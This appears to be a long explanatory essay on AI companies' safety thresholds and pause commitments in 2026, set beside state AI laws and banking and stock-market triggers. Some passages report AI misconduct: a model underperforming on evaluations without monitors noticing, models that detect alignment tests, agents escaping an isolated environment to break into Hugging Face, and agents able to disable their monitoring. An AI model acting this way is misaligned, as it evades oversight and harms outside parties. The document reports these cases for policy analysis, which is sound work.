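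Acting on a forecast makes sense here because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic conceded in the filing that it had previously failed to spot such an acceleration in time. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test. The filing did not identify the future models or give dates, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

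### The threshold Anthropic did not have

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model from the public because the model was so good at finding software flaws. It gave access only to chosen partners through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. This is a staged release, in which a developer first gives access to the users most likely to reduce the danger and widens access later.

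No written threshold required Anthropic to restrict Mythos. The company's current policy lists four thresholds, covering known weapons, new weapons, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and automated research. None covers helping people carry out cyberattacks, and Anthropic has not added or removed such a threshold since April, according to the policy's change log. The sabotage threshold may well have applied to Mythos, but it mainly commits the company to describing the risk in its reports. Anthropic therefore made the decision ad hoc. It was free to do so, and at the start of April it had amended the policy to make clear that it could pause development whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026).

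The improvised response was sensible. It suited the hazard, because defenders can often fix a flaw quickly once they know about it, and it was easy to widen. OpenAI had a written cyber threshold and still responded similarly to Astra. Without a threshold, however, outsiders could not predict the restriction, and the policy gave them no standard for judging who should get access or when the restriction should end. The policy also did not oblige Anthropic to restrict the next model with the same abilities.

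### How triggers fail

Many thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", which people interpret differently. Anthropic admitted that its levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was unclear which capability the High threshold for biology described.

Numerical thresholds help less than one might hope. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress, which it defines as two years' worth of progress in one year. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure combining computing power and efficiency, the doubled rate is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In August 2026 the company reported that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. Zinner recounts that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures.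 METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. With a result so close to the threshold, whether Anthropic crossed it depends on how people measure the baseline.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not establish that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time the trial ended. Any trial that takes longer than the gap between model releases will have this problem.

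By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to show without subjective judgments that its models had not reached a threshold for AI research. Anthropic says it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This made the reports a routine duty that did not depend on a difficult decision about the threshold.

Another problem is that models can recognise when somebody is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects a test may not change its behaviour, but its good behaviour in that test is weaker evidence of what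 it will do elsewhere.

A model could undermine capability thresholds by hiding what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without monitors noticing. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding doesn't establish that it would do so unprompted. The framework already proposed using testing methods that overcome deliberate underperformance, or else assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability. The cautious limit would set off more triggers, since testers would have to treat a low score as possibly false.

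### Thresholds that move

Companies often rewrite their safety policies shortly before they have to apply them to a new model. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that only a few employees would be able to steal the model. The argument is fair, but making it so close to the release made it less convincing.

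In May 2026, two weeks before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological weapons. The old threshold referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and the new one refers to replacing world-leading specialists, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, since a model could help an expert team a great deal without being able to replace the member with the rarest skills.

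Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July 2026. Under the July wording, the threshold was not crossed if the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing, even if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later, despite the narrower wording. OpenAI announced changes to its framework 11 days after the first warning about Astra. Constantin (2026) linked the changes to that warning in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

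Some rewriting of these policies is healthy, because people learn more about a danger as it gets closer. In 2024 Anthropic concluded that early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own did not call for stronger safeguards, so it stopped treating them as an automatic trigger. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it learned something or because the rule was inconvenient.

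Some critics of the companies have proposed retroactive if-then commitments, based on what a careful person would have written in 2020, before anyone had got used to today's models. Such a person might have promised to pause if an AI appeared to deceive its developers or fake good behaviour. Models have since done these things, or come close. The critics therefore argue that companies should pause now, until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the companies have put them in place. They say companies should pause even if it is unclear whether a model has crossed the line, because it is enough that the model looks potentially dangerous.

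The weakness of this argument is that nobody made the promise, and people writing it today can choose whichever old fear best supports their conclusion. A writer in 2020 would also have known much less about which behaviours were harmful and which were easy to correct. The argument would be more reliable if it used promises that companies actually made. Anthropic publishes its earlier policies, so a reviewer could apply the 2023 text to a 2026 model and ask the company to explain every difference in the result.

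### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about a different kind of measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ]

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number means better prediction.

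On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

Developers can calculate perplexity, a single number, early and with little compute, and it can keep falling after a model has scored 100% on ordinary tests. It can also show when progress speeds up or slows down. METR calculated from OpenAI's published record that the underlying measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

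On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. A limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became much better at, for example, breaking into software.

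Even honest companies would need to agree on how to calculate perplexity. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character text equally well, with a total error (the sum of −ln pᵢ) of 700. A model that divides the text into 250 tokens has a perplexity of exp(700/250), or about 16, while one that divides it into 200 tokens has a perplexity of exp(700/200), or about 33. Dividing the error by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to choose a text that none of them had trained on.

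Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only trigger. Perplexity isn't based on a threat model, so no particular value corresponds to the ability to make a weapon. It would work better as an early warning. If it starts falling unusually fast, companies could run their tests for specific dangers sooner and choose safeguards based on the results.

### Tests for a well-written trigger

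A company can check a draft by giving two outside experts the same results and asking each whether the model has crossed the threshold. If they disagree, the company should add examples of results that would count and results that would not. It should also write down what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it usually has been in biology.

A company should be able to start its response on the day the trigger is met. Anthropic's plan for automated research includes becoming better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It reached that goal for its biological weapons filters in October 2026, a month before it declared the threshold met, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). By contrast, a company that promises to halt until somebody specifies the safeguards leaves the hardest work, specifying them, until the emergency.

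Outsiders should be able to see the evidence behind the decision. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company began bringing in assessors from METR and three other organisations in November 2026 to evaluate its models and safeguards. Access is less useful if the assessors cannot share what they learn. Anthropic's redactions stopped METR from passing on forecasts about future models, the kind of evidence behind the November decision.

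A trigger for biological weapons risk could meet all these tests. The developer would measure how much more each new model helps novices make such weapons than the tools of 2021 did. Unless it could show that the extra help was small, it would switch on filters and stronger security. Outside assessors would see the full results before the model's release and publish their opinion. A further study with a fixed deadline would determine whether the safeguards stayed on. Any change to the trigger's wording would apply only to models that had not yet entered testing.

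This trigger would put safeguards on some harmless models. That is acceptable when the safeguards are filters on a narrow set of topics, which Anthropic found it could run at reasonable cost. The developer should need stronger evidence before halting development, which costs far more.

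## Making a commitment hold when it becomes costly

A halt in development hurts a company most when its rivals carry on. In 2023 Anthropic promised to halt if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, partly because of competition. Meanwhile, several governments have begun to turn such promises into legal duties, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 was an early test of those laws.

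### The promise Anthropic withdrew

The first *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out levels of safeguards, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced safety procedures. In October 2024 Anthropic described the commitment more plainly as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

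Under version 3.0, it does. An appendix lists three situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
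| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Several companies are close together and at least one is careless | Nothing specific |

The appendix has no entry for the last situation, the one that most worries people who fear a race. The old promise would have applied there, but the new one applies where a company loses least by pausing. A company with a long lead can stop for a while without losing it, and a company whose rivals are all careful gives up little by being careful too. The new promise also depends on evidence about competitors, and Anthropic expects that it will often have too little to tell which situation it is in.

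Anthropic made clear in April that it can still pause whenever it likes. But a company that is only free to pause has made no commitment that rivals and regulators can rely on when they plan.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to society depends on what all AI developers do together. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

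Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company's models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival's add 6, and that the rival's would add 7 if it could not copy the careful company's safety research. If the careful company stops, the total falls from 8 to 7, so it should stop. If losing the research would instead raise the rival's risk by 3 points, the total would rise to 9, and the careful company should continue. The decision therefore depends on how much the company's safety research helps others, which the company estimates itself. The example also leaves out that the careful company's progress pushes its rival to hurry, which is a reason to stop.

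The company also doubted that it could meet the stricter levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a US research institute, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A promise to pause until such security existed could have meant stopping indefinitely. Anthropic had left the upper levels largely undefined, so it could have defined them to be easy to meet. It decided that this would defeat their purpose, and openly changed the policy instead.

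Politics mattered too. Anthropic had hoped that when its models reached a threshold, governments and other companies would see the danger and act alongside the company. But its test results were too ambiguous to persuade many people, and US policy moved towards competitiveness and growth. In a statement that Firstpost quotes, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

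In the story behind that phrase, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. The ropes help only because he cannot undo them. His predictable change of mind is another case of time inconsistency. The board member was in effect arguing that the song might contain useful information, which can be true. A company learns a great deal between making a promise and having to keep it, and some of what Anthropic learned, especially about how little its tests could prove, was a good reason to rewrite the thresholds.

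Competition was a weaker reason, because Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023 and made the promise anyway. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Many expected Anthropic to keep making some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. Mowshowitz also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

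People who work on AI safety also disagree about whether pledges of this kind were ever a good use of effort. Critics think advocates should have pushed for liability and licensing laws, which affect companies from the first day and don't depend on anyone proving that a model has crossed a threshold. Defenders answer that calls to slow AI down directly have achieved even less, whereas companies now routinely test for dangerous abilities and several governments have copied parts of the pledges into law. Both sides can be right, because the pledges seem to have changed what companies do before a release much more than anyone's willingness to stop.

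### OpenAI's clause for careless rivals

OpenAI had already written an exception for competition into its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own required safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

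This is an escape clause much like those economists study, and the penalty for using it is public embarrassment. It is better than a silent retreat. It is also better than Anthropic's appendix in one respect, because it deals with the careless rival directly and sets a minimum.

But the minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. If OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it restrains OpenAI least when the competitor has been most reckless, because OpenAI can argue that its weaker filters add little risk if anybody can already get the dangerous help elsewhere. If every company had the same clause, the least protective one could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI also decides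 for itself whether it has met the conditions.

### A delay that no rule required

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the withdrawn promise. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, and numbered more than a thousand within a week.

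Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities.

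Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. No trigger required it either. Anthropic had declared earlier that month that its threshold for automated research had been met, but the response it had planned in February consisted of security projects, monitoring and reports, not a pause. The delay was therefore discretionary, and nine months earlier Anthropic had argued against promising to pause alone.

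The two positions are compatible because a company can refuse an open-ended promise and still choose a short delay that it knows it can withstand. The delay does count against the prediction that Anthropic would do nothing inconvenient, but it is poor evidence about what the company would do if a rule required a six-month delay while a competitor was about to overtake it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or between one and two hours for each day of delay. This is probably partly because the smaller experiments continued and researchers could keep improving the design before training began. The estimate does not measure what Anthropic might gain from better security, which was the delay's stated purpose.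 It does suggest that a pause by one company in one kind of work gives the rest of the world very little extra time to prepare.

### Laws that turn promises into duties

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most ambitious US state bills on AI have failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do have become law. The modest laws all require developers to publish a safety framework and keep it up to date. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation counted three states with such laws by August 2026 (ARI, 2026). California's SB 53 came first, followed by laws in New York and Illinois.

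| Law | Main duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest penalty | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No, it starts in January 2027 |
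| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce the gravest risks, report incidents to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but with fines only from August 2026 |

SB 53 applies in full to companies that have trained a very large model and earn more than $500 million a year. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid choosing between acting on too little knowledge and acting too late. The law lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives officials ways to check it, partly to improve later laws.

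The duty to follow the published framework matters most here. A company that ignored its own safety policy in 2024 risked embarrassment, but in 2026 the state's attorney general can sue a company for ignoring its SB 53 framework. The company still writes the framework, though, and a cautious legal department will want it to promise little. The company can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

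Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a separate document from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments. Separating the documents may be sensible, since the laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways, but it also means the more ambitious document is probably harder to enforce.

The duty has already led to a first dispute. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued in September that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. If the group is right, the case would be simple, because it would depend on whether OpenAI published the assessments, not on how dangerous the models were.

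The European code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it are binding. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with those duties, while others must show it another way. Illinois's law adds outside audits. Without them, the company is often the only one that knows whether it followed its framework.

Penalties look small beside the cost of keeping a promise. A company just above the $500 million in annual revenue at which all of SB 53 applies takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The maximum European fine, 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, equals about 11 days of revenue. A company could rationally pay the fine rather than accept a long pause. These laws are therefore better at enforcing duties that cost little, such as publishing a document or reporting an incident, than at enforcing a promise to stop.

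A congressional proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would take the choice of thresholds away from companies. Federal agencies, including the national laboratories, would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as bank examiners do in banks, with full access to models and facilities.

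The proposal's liability rules cover only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, where a contractor that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings could face civil penalties. An ordinary commercial model would be subject to the hazard scale and the examiners, but the outline does not specify the penalty for ignoring them. The proposal is a plan for legislation and is not yet binding.

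Its hardest task would be meeting the six-month deadline. Government scientists' access to classified knowledge about weapons would help, but they would face the same ambiguous test results as the companies. The examiners might be more useful than the scale, because they could see the results as they came in instead of depending on what a company chose to publish.

Other federal plans are closer to the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares those laws with a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) that would regulate frontier developers nationally. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other advocacy groups asked for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. They feared that Congress would replace strong state laws with a weaker national one.

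### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident was the kind of event these laws were meant to reveal. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 agents had taken part.

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law, SB 53, did not cover the break-in. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mostly by its results. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, but this break-in injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The drafters had pictured a disaster with casualties,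 but the first big loss of control was a near miss. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

European law did better on paper. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, though future ones may not be. The code of practice gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it. But in July the European Commission could not yet fine anyone, and New York's 72-hour rule had not taken effect.

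Most of the response was improvised. Two days after the disclosure, two members of Congress unveiled a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). It would also require companies to report incidents and build the technical means to shut their models down. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

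After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may have been good public relations, but it also made commercial sense. OpenAI was going to spend more on safety anyway, and a stricter law would make its competitors do the same. A company facing this collective action problem may welcome a rule that applies to everybody, because it cannot afford to be careful alone.

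Bonta sued on 16 November, almost four months after the disclosure. The suit rests on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, left out protections built into its public products, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details, and that it answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages.

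OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. It pointed out that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled yet. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can publish a thorough report on one famous incident and still say little about 80 others.

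*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to. The court order could matter far more than the penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a judge treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000. Courts can also count violations by the number of people a company misled, which would produce a much larger sum, but that depends on the claim of deception.

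Bonta argues that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive because its conduct did not match them. If he wins, companies' voluntary safety promises will become easier to enforce, since a company that breaks one may have misled the public. Companies would then have a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. The complaint also draws on OpenAI's own published findings, such as its October report that agents inside the company could disable their monitoring. Companies that see their findings might be used this way may publish less. Legislators could reduce that risk by making incident reports compulsory and limiting their use in lawsuits, so that a company loses more by hiding an incident than by reporting it.

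### Making promises harder to break

A light burden is the best predictor so far of whether a company keeps a commitment. Anthropic has kept its affordable biological weapons filters but withdrew its promise to pause before ever having to carry it out. Anthropic is only one company, but OpenAI similarly paused only part of its work on Astra. People writing commitments can therefore divide a burdensome promise into smaller ones. A 14-day wait before using a new model for research is much easier to keep than an open-ended halt, and someone can check it by counting the days.

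A written promise also changes what happens inside a company before the promise becomes hard to keep. Anthropic says its old policy forced it to develop better filters, because staff knew that a model could not launch without them. The company is judging its own policy, but the filters exist, and it had a deadline for them. Its newer roadmap relies on the same effect but has weaker wording. Anthropic will grade itself publicly and try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it.

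Conditional promises, in which each company agrees to be careful if the others are, would deal with competition most directly, because nobody falls behind if everybody delays together. But companies would need to verify one another's safeguards, and at present they mostly cannot. Outside assessors with access to several companies could confirm that each had kept its promise without revealing trade secrets. Until such checks exist, both Anthropic's appendix and OpenAI's exception depend on one company's guess about a competitor.

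Public criticism has a mixed record. The complaints in February did not restore the promise. In November, Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement and shortly before a planned share sale, when its reputation mattered more than usual. The timing suggests that criticism may have contributed, but Amodei gave other reasons, and Anthropic may well have been considering a decision about such a huge training run before the statement appeared.

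Nobody in these cases has properly tried requiring a company to give notice before it weakens a promise. Anthropic's board has to approve a new version of the company's policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company may publish it on the day it takes effect. SB 53 allows a company to explain a change weeks after making it. If companies had to give 60 days' notice except in real emergencies, employees, customers and officials could object while the old promise still applied.

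Employees are often the only people who know that a company is about to break a promise. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, protects them from retaliation, and bars contract terms that would stop them from raising safety concerns. It also pays for an outside review about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were safe. In their September letter, the advocacy groups cited several whistleblowers' accounts as a reason for the Senate to act, though insiders usually bring problems to light only after the decision has been made.

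Each of these devices lets someone decide, when keeping the commitment becomes hard, that this case is different. US banking law tries to remove that freedom from both banks and their supervisors by requiring officials to step in when a bank's capital falls below a fixed level.

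## What automatic triggers have done in banking and on stock exchanges

Before 1991, US regulators could choose how to treat weak banks and were usually lenient. In the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, when many institutions specialising in home loans failed, critics blamed regulators for acting too late. Closing a bank is unpopular and exposes its losses at once, while a regulator who waits can hope for a recovery. But the owners of a nearly insolvent bank have little left to lose and good reason to gamble with depositors' money. If the gamble fails, the federal fund that insures deposits pays more than if the regulator had closed the bank earlier.

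Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half of the cases, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. The *Bank Supervision* testimony added that regulators should have been tougher in 37 of the 72 cases, and that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. GAO proposed tripwires that would force regulators to act, and later that year Congress created such a system, called prompt corrective action.

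### The capital ladder

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold everything at the values in its accounts and paid its debts. Regulators compare it with the bank's assets using several ratios. The risk-based ratios weight risky loans more heavily than safe bonds, while the leverage ratio weights all assets equally. Tier 1 capital is the most dependable kind, mainly shareholders' equity. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists the levels then in force, some of which regulators have since raised.

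| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% | Bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
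| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% | Tighter restrictions, which can include dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Any | Any | Any, if tangible equity is 2% of assets or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank is undercapitalised if it misses any one of the required ratios. For example, a fast-growing bank with 9% total capital and 6% Tier 1 capital would be undercapitalised if its leverage ratio were 3.5%.

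Regulators can also move a bank down a category for unsafe practices, after giving it notice and a chance to be heard, so the categories set only a minimum response. Congress also let regulators set most of the capital thresholds. The U.S. Code, for example, defines a significantly undercapitalised bank only as one "significantly below" a required minimum. This should have made the triggers easy to update, but by 2011 regulators had not changed them in nearly two decades.

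### What the triggers achieved

Few banks failed in the years after 1991, so the first serious test came with the financial crisis. From the start of 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. By the end of that period, 270 had failed and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the regulators' list of problem banks. Another 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered.

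Congress had wanted to protect the fund, but all 270 failures cost it money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without reaching a trigger. After adjusting for the banks' condition before they failed, GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

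The triggers may have done more good than this comparison shows, because all 295 banks operated under the same law. Officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the triggers. If so, much of the benefit is at banks that never got into trouble, which is the kind of benefit Kydland and Prescott expected from a binding rule. The officials also said that 90 days' warning gives potential buyers time to examine a failing bank, which leads to higher bids. But these officials run the system, and GAO did not measure either benefit.

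The clearest weakness was that the triggers acted late, because a bank's capital falls only when the bank records a loss, after borrowers have stopped paying. At the end of 2007, troubled loans made up 3.2% of assets at the banks that later failed and 1% at healthy ones. Capital then fell so quickly that 108 of the 270 banks skipped the first stage and entered the process as significantly or critically undercapitalised. Nearly half failed within two quarters of becoming undercapitalised. A review by the banking agencies' inspectors general, published by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011), found that regulators had applied the rules properly but that the reliance on capital had limited what the rules could do.

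Regulators had earlier warnings and were free to act on them, but they often waited. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a watch list within two years of failing, typically for 631 days. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, 28% faced no enforcement action until the last 90 days before failure.

GAO recommended that regulators consider additional, earlier triggers, such as one based on the quality of a bank's loans. An earlier trigger would affect more banks that were going to survive. In GAO's statistical model, an average bank had a 2.8% chance of failing within a year. A large rise in troubled loans (one standard deviation) increased this to 7.8%, so more than nine in ten of these banks would still survive the year. A risk of that size might justify a closer inspection or a limit on growth, but not closing the bank.

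### Silicon Valley Bank

The capital triggers never fired at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. The bank served technology start-ups and had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost market value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank ignore such losses on bonds it intends to keep until they mature. Silicon Valley Bank had about $15 billion of these losses and about $16 billion of equity, so it was nearly insolvent at market prices even though its official capital ratios put it in the top category.

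On 8 March the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on other bonds and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion by the following morning. More than 90% of the deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so each customer had reason to withdraw before the others did. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The automatic triggers, which end with a 90-day deadline, were too slow to help in a run that lasted about two days.

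Supervisors had seen problems here too. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, but no rule made action compulsory when warnings accumulated.

Federal law normally requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to resolve a failed bank at the least cost to its insurance fund, which usually leaves uninsured depositors with losses. The 1991 reform included a systemic-risk exception for cases where this would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary decides after consulting the president. On Sunday 12 March 2023, officials used it to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which regulators closed that day.

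The officials improvised the decision using a power they already had in law. They knew who had to agree, and the law required other banks to repay the fund. This escape clause with a penalty let them act in a weekend. But the penalty falls mostly on other banks, and large depositors have learned that they may not lose money if their bank fails, so they have less reason to avoid a risky one.

### Halting a stock market

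Share prices can collapse in minutes, so stock exchanges use triggers that leave people almost nothing to decide. In 1988, US exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading after a steep fall. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost 22.6% in one day the year before.

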